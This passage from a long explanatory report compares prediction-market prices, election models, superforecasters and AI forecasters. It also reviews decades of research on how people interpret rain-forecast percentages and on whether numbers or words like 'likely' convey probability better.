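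Clinton and Huang found that prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, and that their daily changes were only weakly correlated. On 62 of the 65 days before the 2024 election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1. CNN shows Kalshi's prices and the *Wall Street Journal* shows Polymarket's, so their audiences may see different chances for the same event on the same day.

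### Political prices sit too close to 50%

Le measured calibration directly, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each topic and each distance from the outcome, he estimated how prices relate to what happened:

$$\text{logit}(P) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here p is the price and P is the chance that the contract pays out. If a is close to zero, the formula amounts to raising the odds implied by the price to the power b. Prices can then be read directly as probabilities if b is 1, but they are too close to 50% if b is above 1 and too extreme if b is below 1.

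For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the outcome, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, which Le puts at roughly 83%. By the same arithmetic, a 30-cent political contract paid out about 17% of the time. The table applies Le's slopes to a 70-cent price and ignores a, so the figures are approximate.

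| What a 70-cent price on Kalshi meant | Under an hour before | 1–2 days before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

Sports prices are close to right in the last two days before an event. Over long horizons, prices on most topics are too close to 50%, and political prices are miscalibrated at nearly every horizon. Polymarket shows the same pattern in politics, so a quirk of one exchange is unlikely to be the cause. Le's long-range slope would lower the 36% that CNN's ticker showed for an American takeover of part of Greenland by 2029 to about 27%.

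The exact figures are uncertain. One election settles hundreds of contracts at once, so thousands of political contracts amount to far fewer independent tests. If favourites happened to do well in the 2024 cycle, the slope would look steeper than it really is. Le estimates that about half the variation in his slopes is noise. His data also end before the upsets of 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* counted "big surprises" in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, according to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

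An error in this direction is fairly mild for readers. Someone who rounds a 70% political forecast up to "about 80%" will be closer to the truth than someone who takes it literally. A newsroom could publish a corrected figure, but it would be publishing its own model, and the correction might not hold for the next election.

Live prices can also lag behind events. Angelini and De Angelis compared Kalshi's prices during 1,438 professional basketball games with win probabilities that they calculated from the score and the clock. Prices just before the games were well calibrated. During play, prices moved in the right direction but made only about 64% of the adjustment they should have made in the same minute, and the rest took several minutes. If a basket should have raised a team's chance from 50% to 60%, the price first went to about 56%. The lag was worse in markets with little trading.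 Election-night tickers may lag too, though counties report less often than basketball teams score, so prices would have more time to adjust.

### Markets, models and people in the 2026 midterms

In November 2026, markets, models and human panels all had forecasts out for the same races. The *New York Times* scored the markets and the models. Markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but pulled ahead near Election Day as the polls and forecasts went stale, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). G. Elliott Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne, which sells election forecasts, reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the analysis covered individual races and that the markets overtook his model only in the final days.

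This pattern makes sense because traders know little in August that isn't already in the polls and models, but in the final week they can react to news that slower models don't yet reflect. So market prices add the least information in the months when networks have the most airtime to fill with them.

Traders can also repeat the polls' mistakes. Before the Wisconsin primary for governor that Francesca Hong lost as a 95% favourite, polls put the winner, David Crowley, far behind, and Kalshi's traders also gave him little chance. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* quotes Eddie Vale, a strategist on Crowley's campaign, complaining that traders are "just reacting belatedly to public information". That is a fair complaint about this race, at least. A viewer who sees a poll and a market price agree may count them as two pieces of evidence when they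 are closer to one.

Forecasters' claims to have beaten their rivals need careful reading. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026), Morris reports that his model gave the Democrats a 79% chance of winning the Senate, against about 76% on both markets, 82% from Nate Silver's model and roughly even odds from *The Economist*. He also reports that it beat Kalshi on all 95 days from 1 August. But all 95 days were scored against the same outcome. His model gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi's traders did on every day, so once the Democrats won, it was bound to score better on every day.

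Scores for individual races are more informative, and they conflict. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races from the day before the vote. The superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better). Alaska was still counting votes, and the company assumed a Democratic win there. A Republican win would have raised the scores to 0.108 and 0.130, changing each by more than the original gap between them.

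*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) found the market ahead of Silver's model over 415 House races, by 0.025 to 0.029. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. In 289 of those districts the two scores were nearly identical, presumably because most seats are safe. Safe seats also raise hit rates. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's midterm forecasts were "about 98 percent accurate", but that figure means little without knowing how many of the races were in doubt.

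Just before an election, it hardly matters whether a reader sees the forecast of a good model, a busy prediction market or a panel of superforecasters. Their Brier scores differ by less than 0.02, while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

### When a headline number is cheap to move

Anyone who wants to influence what the public believes about a race has a reason to push the prices it sees. In 1999, Berlin's Free Democrats asked members to buy the party's contracts when the price stood at 4.23%, just short of the 5% of the vote that a party needs to enter the state parliament. On 23 October 2012, somebody placed a large order for Mitt Romney's contracts on the exchange Intrade, raising his price from just under 41 cents to nearly 49 and making the presidential race look almost tied. According to Free Systems, the price soon fell back and the media barely noticed. Nobody has confirmed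 who placed the order.

Attempts to manipulate prices usually fail in busy markets because when a manipulator drives a price too high, other traders can profit by betting against it. In the Iowa market on the 2000 election, one trader repeatedly placed oversized orders, and each time other traders profited by taking the other side and brought the price back. Kalshi describes a similar case in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, where a trader put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt and, according to the company, moved the odds for nine seconds.

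A wrong price can last longer in a thin market, because few people are around to trade against it, and markets tend to be thin early on. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites research on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market showing that the effect of a given amount of trading on the price shrank more than tenfold over the market's ten months. Trading that moved the price by half a point just before the election could have moved it by five points or more near the start.

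A trader who moves a market's price has little effect on news readers unless journalists report that price. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 news articles and found 44,976 price jumps of at least five percentage points driven by heavy one-sided trading. In the days after a jump, articles quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than was normal for that market. The size of the jump mattered much less than how prominent the market already was.

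Ibrahim and Zaki then divided the cost of a five-point move by the chance that a news article would quote the market within a week. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that moving an obscure market costs $8,000 and there is a 1% chance that an article quotes it, while moving a famous market costs $80,000 and the chance is 10%. Either way, the manipulator spends an average of $800,000 per quotation. Ibrahim and Zaki's actual estimates stayed between $0.7 million and $1 million from the least prominent markets to the most prominent, which is a lot for a prankster but not much for a presidential campaign.

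None of this shows that anyone manipulated anything. A big news event could both move the price and lead journalists to quote the odds. The estimate assumes that each journalist decides whether to quote a price, and the deals of 2025 and 2026 weaken that assumption. If a panel or ticker shows a contract all day, the chance that the audience sees a move is close to 100%, so reaching them costs only as much as moving the price. Hall calculated that cost at about $30,000 for JD Vance's 2028 contract, though the price would probably have fallen back quickly.

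A displayed prediction-market probability costs least to move when the contract is obscure or years from its outcome, when the screen shows the last trade price instead of an average, and when other traders treat a jump as news and trade in the same direction.

Fabricated evidence could also distort the probabilities. In August 2026 a 21-year-old published invented polls of the Los Angeles mayor's race and of contests in Wisconsin and Nevada, under the name of a firm that did not exist. Several news organisations reported them as real, and Mayor Karen Bass shared one that showed her ahead. People suspected a scheme to profit on prediction markets, but according to Michigan Public, Kalshi found no bets by him on those races and a Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account. He called it a social experiment. Kalshi's spokesman said that its markets "barely reacted at all"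 and described them as a filter for misinformation. If so, traders did better than the newsrooms that reported the polls, but the evidence comes from Kalshi itself.

### Where AI systems stand against the best people

At the end of 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as the best humans on the standard kind of question, which is whether a stated event will happen by a stated date.

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research group Epoch AI, half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and computers generate the other half from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, and the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large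 language models predict the future?*. By July 2026 the institute had announced a likely tie, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results in this comparison come from a single exercise in 2024, while the machines keep improving. The company sells human forecasts, but its objection to this comparison is sound. It doesn't apply to tests where people and machines answer the same questions in the same season, and those tests support the same conclusion.

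In one such test, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The summer gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though individual professionals still took the top four places. In the Metaculus Cup, humans and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season. On 20 August a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies.

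A newsroom can't assume every chatbot will do this well. The leading systems are specialised forecasting tools, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general chatbots about six months behind them. In Metaculus's summer test, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

An AI forecast does not necessarily add anything to a market price, either. On ForecastBench's market questions, each forecaster receives the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters, human and machine, and found that 442 scored worse than that price. None beat it by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of tests. An AI system is therefore most useful to a newsroom on questions that have no market.

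Nobody has shown that AI forecasters do well on certain kinds of questions that journalists often care about. One kind is conditional, such as "If the Democrats win, how likely is a stock-market crash?" The institute tested such questions about a year ago, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Its researchers told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind superforecasters on these questions. Another kind is causal, such as whether a Democratic win would make a crash more likely or the same bad economy leads to both. Nobody can observe the answer in the real world, so the institute is building a test inside a strategy game that researchers can replay with one thing changed.

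The third weak spot is progress in AI itself, which the best human and machine forecasters underestimate year after year. AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of 2026. That summer, these forecasters had given it a 5% chance of doing so.

### The sources side by side

The official rain forecast is still the standard for calibration. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked thousands of American rain forecasts and found that it rained about as often as the forecasters said it would, across the range of percentages. Weather forecasters have an easier job than election forecasters because they face similar situations every day, work from physical models and learn the outcome by the next morning. The subject alone does not explain their good calibration, since Kalshi's traders price weather contracts too extremely in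 the last hours.

In the data, it has rained about 30 times in 100 when the forecast gave a 30% chance, but events priced at 30 cents in political markets a week ahead have happened about 17 times in 100, even though the two probabilities may look identical on a screen.

| Source | Evidence on its probabilities | Main weakness beside a news story |
|---|---|---|
| Official rain forecasts | Well calibrated over thousands of forecasts | Few, at short range |
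| Sports markets before a game | Close to calibrated in the last two days | Lag behind events during play |
| Political markets | Too close to 50%; strong in the final days of a race | Thin and cheap to move early; the deadline is easy to miss |
| Election models | Level with markets or ahead for most of the 2026 midterms | Too few elections to test them; go stale near the end |
| Superforecasters | Slightly ahead of Polymarket on 16 Senate races | Slow and expensive; small samples |
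| Leading AI systems | Level with the best humans on standard questions | Unproven on conditional and causal questions; general chatbots lag |

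## What have decades of rain forecasts taught the public about probabilities?

American forecasters have given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965. No other numerical probability has reached as many people as regularly for as long. If seeing probabilities every day is enough to teach people what they mean, Americans should have learned it from rain forecasts.

Other countries started later. Dutch forecasts began to include the chance of rain in 1975, and some German newspapers and stations followed in the late 1980s. Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, doubted that the public would understand the numbers or want them, and did not put them online until late 2011. The BBC added them to its weather app in 2018.

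### What "30% chance of rain" means

In *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (2007), Marsh, of the American National Weather Service, gives the official meaning. A 30% chance of rain on Tuesday is a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inches of rain, about a quarter of a millimetre, will fall at a particular point that day. The number doesn't measure how hard it will rain or for how long. The period matters because the chance for a whole day is at least as high as the chance for its afternoon, just as the chance of a strike on Iran by December was higher than the chance of one by February.

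The percentage in a rain forecast is the chance of rain at a given point, but many people think it is the share of the area that will get wet. Averaged over a county, the chance equals the share of the county expected to get wet. That average is 30% if showers are certain to cover 30% of the county, and also if there is a 50% chance of a storm that would soak 60% of it (0.5 × 0.6 = 30%). People who read the percentage as coverage wrongly assume that it will definitely rain somewhere.

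Official wording encourages people to confuse the chance of rain with the area it will cover. The National Weather Service describes a 30–50% probability with both "chance" and "scattered", which refers to area. In 2002 the Dutch weather institute's website explained 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

### Asking people to define it

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey from autumn 2002 in which 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens were paid to interpret that phrase. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is the standard reading. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people did in each European city, where the most common choice was 30% of the time. Europeans also most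 often picked the standard reading as the worst of the three, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

When people answered in their own words, several thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Most people could restate the number correctly, as 3 in 10 or as odds of 7 to 3 against, but they didn't know the reference class, the set of cases that the 30% referred to.

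The same confusion occurs outside weather. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

Other researchers have asked other groups similar questions. Allan Murphy and colleagues (1980) questioned residents of Eugene, Oregon. John Handmer and Beth Proudley (2007) questioned Australians, Rebecca Morss and colleagues (2008) surveyed the American public, and Susan Joslyn and colleagues (2009) tested university students.

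| Study | Who answered | Share choosing the correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 79 people in Eugene, mostly students | 39% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 103 New Yorkers | About 65% |
| Handmer and Proudley | Australian public | 79% |
| Handmer and Proudley | Australian weather forecasters | 55% |
| Morss and colleagues | 1,520 Americans | About 19% |
| Joslyn and colleagues | University students | 43% |

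The American results alone range from 19% to 65%. Understanding surely didn't vary that much, so differences in the samples and answer choices must explain much of the gap. Murphy's team offered both "at any one particular point" and "somewhere" in the forecast area, and 56% wrongly chose the second. Gigerenzer's list had no similarly misleading option.

Some experts also get this distinction wrong. Only 55% of the Australian forecasters chose the correct reading, though some did not issue probability forecasts. Even the systematic review *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes the correct reading as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on the stated percentage of days, which is close to the answer that Murphy's team marked wrong.

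A low score does not always mean that people are badly confused. *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2016) found that most of the 1,337 people in its two studies, in Britain and the United States, misread the forecast. But the same two psychologists later objected to the test in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, arguing that "days like tomorrow" is a cumbersome phrase that people avoid even when they have the right idea. When they offered the reading that a given percentage of simulations predict rain, the vast majority chose it. Some people may have picked that answer because it sounds scientific. Still, it does not imply that rain is certain, so people who choose it have avoided the worst error.

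### Did long exposure remove the misreading?

New Yorkers had seen rain probabilities for longest and did best, but in the other cities longer exposure did not go with better understanding. In Amsterdam, most people still misread the forecasts after 27 years. Gigerenzer and colleagues also calculated the share of each person's life that had included such forecasts, and people with a larger share were slightly more likely to choose the correct reading. The correlation was 0.2, so exposure accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

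The misreading has persisted. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, addressed viral videos claiming that everyone had been reading weather apps wrongly and that the percentage was really the share of the area that would get rain.

Oddly, experience does not correct this misreading. People who think that 30% means rain for 30% of the day should expect some rain on every day with a 30% forecast, and they will see none on about seven in ten of those days. But they can decide each time that the forecaster was wrong. Nobody tells them that they misread the forecast, and they may never need to find out as long as they take an umbrella when the number is high.

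Explanation seems to help more than exposure does. Joslyn's team found that students made significantly fewer errors when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain, as in "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain". Stating the chance of no rain makes it hard to believe that rain is certain. A pie-chart icon helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Decisions with and without the number

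People look much more competent when researchers ask them to make a decision. In three experiments published in 2012, Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had participants run a road-maintenance company. On each cold night, they chose whether to pay for salting or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Being the Decider* describes the task. Some participants saw only the forecast low temperature, and others also saw the probability of freezing.

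In a later version of the task, described in PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 psychology students had to pay $1,000 a day for salting. If an unsalted frozen road costs $6,000, salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. A forecast low just above freezing does not tell the manager whether that chance is 10%, which is too low to justify salting, or 30%, which is high enough. In the 2012 experiments, people who saw the probability were more likely to salt when it was worthwhile, and to save their money when it wasn't, than people who saw only the temperature.

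Students in a laboratory may not resemble the public. To see how a wider audience would do, the Met Office ran an online game, which Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019) analyse in *The Met Office Weather Game*. Players chose where and when an ice-cream seller should work, and 8,220 people finished. The game randomly assigned each player a style of forecast. For rain, some saw only a weather symbol, while others also saw a rating (low, medium or high), a percentage, a bar, or some combination of these.

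In each of four rounds, players picked the three of four shifts in which rain was least likely, then stated how likely rain was in each. The game drew the outcome at random from the forecast probabilities and scored players with a version of the Brier score. A player who said 80% gained 21 points if it rained and lost 39 if it didn't. Saying 50% always scored zero, and honest answers scored highest on average. Unlucky players were also told that they had given good advice but it had rained anyway.

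The Met Office feared that percentages would confuse people. The first round of a game tested this by giving every player enough information to choose correctly, whatever style of forecast they saw. Players who saw percentages did as well as the rest. In the third round, players needed the percentages to work out the right answer, and those who had them did clearly better.

The gains did not go only to the well educated. Among players who saw the percentage, 86% of those with degrees answered all four rain questions correctly. So did 69% of those whose highest qualification was the GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at about 16. Among GCSE-level players who saw only the symbol, the figure was 15%. (The paper describes this as 15% "of the questions", but over 80% of all symbol-only players got the second question right, so it presumably means all four.)

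That jump from 15% to 69% overstates what a percentage would add in daily life. The designers included questions that the symbol could not answer, so players who saw only a symbol had to guess to get all four right. The players were also volunteers, better educated than internet users in general, with only a small prize at stake. Still, the result shows that people with little schooling can read a percentage off a screen and use it to rank their options.

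Pictures could still distort how players read the numbers. In the fourth round, one shift had a 90% chance of drizzle and another had a 70% chance of heavy showers. Even players who could see the percentages made more mistakes than in the second round, and all groups underestimated the chance of drizzle. They seem to have assumed that heavier rain was more likely.

When the forecast gave no probability, 43% of players still allowed some chance of rain after seeing a plain sun symbol, and 67% did after seeing "sunny intervals". So when an editor leaves out the probability, readers estimate one themselves, and their estimate may be much worse than the one left out.

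### How strong is the wider evidence?

Ripberger and colleagues tried to collect all the relevant research in a living systematic review, which they update as new studies appear. They searched three databases, earlier reviews and chains of citations, and found 327 studies from weather, health and other fields. Nearly all the studies that compared forecasts with and without probabilities found that including them improved decisions, trust or understanding. The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, published in 2022, concludes that average people can use probabilities if forecasters present them well.

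The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence is narrower than the figure of 327 suggests. For the direct comparison, Ripberger's team cites fifteen studies, and at least eight of them have Joslyn as an author. Many use similar tasks with American students. The review also notes that experiments on numerical formats rarely use representative samples, and that researchers know relatively little about how different kinds of people respond. The Met Office's game is valuable partly because it comes from another country, uses a different task and covers a much wider range of ages.

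Later reviews agree, though they are not independent confirmation. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), an internal review for the Met Office, draws heavily on Ripberger's. Mylne followed it with a two-part paper, *Probability forecasts* (2026), and the Met Office announced that public understanding should not stop it from using such forecasts. Mylne works for the Met Office and helped to design the game. The Met Office has invested in probabilistic forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer. However, it was earlier cautious about using these forecasts, and it changed its practice after seeing evidence.

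People need some skill with numbers to benefit from a probability forecast, but not much. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, Grounds used the salting task to test who benefits from probabilities. Grounds and Joslyn published the work in 2018 and reported that everyone except people with extremely low numeracy made better decisions with the probability, and that no group made worse ones. Numerate people also made better decisions without it, so part of their advantage comes from weighing costs rather than reading forecasts. Ripberger's team adds that less numerate people pay more attention to the story around a risk, while more numerate people focus on the number itself.

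### Using a number without being able to define it

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different abilities. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, a person needs to know that 70% is a stronger reason to carry one than 30%, and roughly what percentage is high enough. Every common misreading preserves that order, because 70% is more than 30% whether people take it as a share of days, hours or the region.

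Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. People who interpreted the forecast percentage correctly said 55.9% on average. The average was 53.5% among those who thought it meant the share of the time it would rain, and 50.6% among those who thought it meant the share of the region that would get rain. American forecasts usually come in steps of ten points, so a person with any of these three thresholds would leave the umbrella at home at 50% and take it at 60%.

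Misreading the number can lead to unnecessary precautions. In the 2009 experiments, students who misread the forecast were more likely to say that they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket, presumably because they thought rain was certain. Carrying an umbrella is a trivial burden, but a farmer who pays to cover a crop every time the chance reaches 30% could spend a lot of money unnecessarily.

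People can therefore use a probability they don't fully understand. It can improve their decisions and bring their beliefs about tomorrow's weather closer to the truth. But neither the road-salting experiments nor the Met Office game tested people afterwards without the forecast. Sixty years of rain forecasts show that people can follow a good probability, but it is still unclear whether doing so makes them better forecasters.

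### What the weather has that the news lacks

Someone who checks the forecast every morning may see forty days with a 30% chance of rain within a year or so, and it will rain on about twelve of them. Election news offers far fewer chances to compare forecasts with results, because even in a midterm year few people follow more than a handful of races.

Feedback on news forecasts is also slower. Everyone knows by evening whether it rained, but a viewer who saw a 36% chance of an American takeover of part of Greenland by 2029 has years to forget the number. The Federal Reserve decides on interest rates about eight times a year, so a regular viewer could learn something from traders' odds on those decisions. The chance of a recession is much harder to learn from, because economists often date a recession's start many months later.

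People also use rain forecasts to make small personal decisions. They choose how likely rain must be before they carry an umbrella, and if they choose badly they get wet or carry it for nothing. Most people who see that a Senate candidate has a 68% chance of winning have nothing comparable to decide. The weather experiments score decisions against known costs, so their encouraging results do not carry over easily to people who only form an opinion.

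Most people have no political reason to want a rain forecast to be wrong. Ripberger's team found four studies of how people interpret probabilities that conflict with their existing beliefs. On subjects such as gun control and climate change, people tended to misread the probabilities in favour of what they already thought, and more numerate people seemed more prone to this. The numeracy that helps people decide whether to salt a road might therefore also help them explain away a poor forecast for their party.

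Climate forecasts for the coming season or year resemble weather forecasts but come less often and take longer to check. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* (Taylor, Dessai and Bruine de Bruin, 2015) reports a survey of 50 representatives of organisations interested in these forecasts, most of them with postgraduate degrees. Those who used the forecasts found them useful but hard to understand, and the gap between usefulness and ease of understanding was wider than for ordinary weather forecasts. The paper suggests that people may tolerate uncertainty about the weather better because they are used to it. The survey is small and relies on people's own ratings, but it suggests that familiarity with daily rain forecasts does little to help even educated professionals understand a forecast for next winter.

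Rain forecasts are also well calibrated, so people can usually take them at face value. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence to a 30% forecast saying that it rains on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction. A newsroom that added such a sentence to a political prediction-market price would have to decide which past cases count as similar. If it used past contracts at the same price, the frequency would often differ from the displayed price, because political prices tend to be too close to 50%.

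## Do numbers give a false impression of precision?

A weather service can back up a 30% chance of rain with thousands of earlier forecasts. A 68% chance printed beside a candidate's name may rest only on the last price in a prediction market with few traders, yet it looks just as exact. Because 68% looks like a measurement, such as a temperature, readers may suppose that somebody can tell it from 67% and that the number reflects solid knowledge.

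American intelligence agencies have long avoided percentages out of concern that they give a false impression of precision, as Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) recount in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council wrote that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages.

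People who complain of false precision may mean that numbers make readers too certain, that a single number hides disagreement and the method behind it, or that numbers make weak sources seem more authoritative. Each of these could be true without the others, but all of them matter less if forecasters can justify the precision of their numbers.

### Can anyone tell 68% from 70%?

One way to find out is to round forecasts and see whether they get worse. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in Tetlock's tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a given date.

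The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broader category and scored it again, using seven, three or two categories. The seven match the official scale of the American intelligence agencies, which runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The three match "low", "moderate" and "high confidence". The two match phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the Brier score rose on the typical question.

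| Forecasters | Typical score with exact numbers | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.121 | +0.9% | +7.3% | +22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | +0.6% | +3.6% | +9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | +1.7% | +54.7% | +141.7% |

Rounding forecasts to three or fewer categories loses a good deal of information, especially from the best forecasters. The superforecasters' percentage losses look dramatic partly because their scores start so close to zero. If one of them gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen, rounding that forecast to about 17%, the middle of the lowest of three categories, makes the score 70 times worse but adds only 0.027 to it.

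Rounding to the seven official categories costs very little. The loss is statistically reliable, but 0.9% of 0.121 is about 0.001.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of categories into which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11, each roughly nine points wide, and the study's regression implies fewer than four for a typical forecaster outside that group. The method probably understates people's abilities, because small losses are hard to detect in someone who made few forecasts. Still, these results don't suggest that even very good forecasters can tell 68% from 70%. Forecasters usually didn't make such fine distinctions, since about three-quarters of all the forecasts were multiples of five.

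The 8 in "68%" is usually false precision, but it does almost no harm. If the real chance is 70%, a reader who believes 68% has an expected penalty of (0.68 − 0.70)² = 0.0004. By Le's estimates, a reader who sees a 70-cent price on a Kalshi political market a week before the outcome and reads it as a 70% chance has a penalty about forty times as large. Printing "about 70%" instead of "68%" would look more modest but would not reduce that larger error.

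### What readers make of "likely"

Newspapers that distrust numbers usually use words instead, but these have also caused serious misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described this as "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it later said he had meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

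In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues report an online experiment with 924 people, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave the lowest, best and highest percentages they thought the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the official scale, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)".

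The researchers then compared each person's range with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the brackets. The link and the hovering text added seven or eight points at most, largely because fewer than half of the people who had them used them.

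Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this measure is too harsh. A person who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the official 55–80%, but scores only 60%. They reanalysed the data by measuring how much of each person's range lay inside the official one. The ranking of the formats barely changed. The average rose to 82% for the brackets but only 51% for words alone, so about half of a typical reader's range for the words still lay outside the official one.

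The meaning of probability words also varies with context. David Budescu and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In one of them, readers took "likely" to mean 54% on average, compared with 73% for Wintle and colleagues' readers. Official scales differ too. The climate panel uses "likely" only for chances above 66%, while American intelligence analysts can use it for a 60% chance.

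The accuracy lost by using a word instead of a number can be estimated in the same units as before. Suppose that an event has a 68% chance and a newspaper calls it "likely". In the 2019 experiment, participants' best estimates of what "likely" meant averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. If newspaper readers interpret the word the same way and believe it, their average penalty is 0.05² + 0.13², or about 0.019. Readers who adopt the 68% figure have no penalty, and readers who stay at 50% have a penalty of 0.032. The word "likely" therefore provides less than half the benefit of "68%", and probably even less than this estimate suggests, because the 13-point figure includes people who saw the official range. Estimates for "unlikely" varied more, with a standard deviation of about 21 points.

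Rounding to seven categories worsened forecasters' scores by only about 0.001, so most of the information lost by using words is lost when people read them. Better-defined scales help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) report in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that people understood scales better when researchers based them on how people already use the words. But a newspaper has no official scale for its columnists, and few readers would look one up.

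In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) confirmed with 1,202 people that putting the number in the text works better, whether alone or next to the word. Some of this advantage arises because a person who has just read "68%" can repeat it. That person may still misread it as a share of the vote, just as many people misread the chance of rain. Even when the sentence included the official range, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

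### Do numbers make people too certain?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser drew predictions from the intelligence agencies' worry that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If they do, people who receive numbers should be more willing to back a risky plan, react more strongly to good and bad odds, or see less need to wait for more information.

To test this, the researchers described three hypothetical operations: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a compound in Syria and "very likely" that special forces could get them out alive if they were there. Half of the participants read those words, and the other half read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. Everyone then rated their support for acting and for waiting on seven-point scales. The participants were 407 officials on advanced military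 courses, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, and 1,458 Americans recruited online.

Numbers did not make participants more willing to act. Among the online participants, support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among 199 officials who read only one version of the rescue, support for it was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words. In the larger group of 208 officials, who judged all three operations, overall support differed by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The result for officials is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests, but it doesn't support the fear that numbers encourage recklessness.

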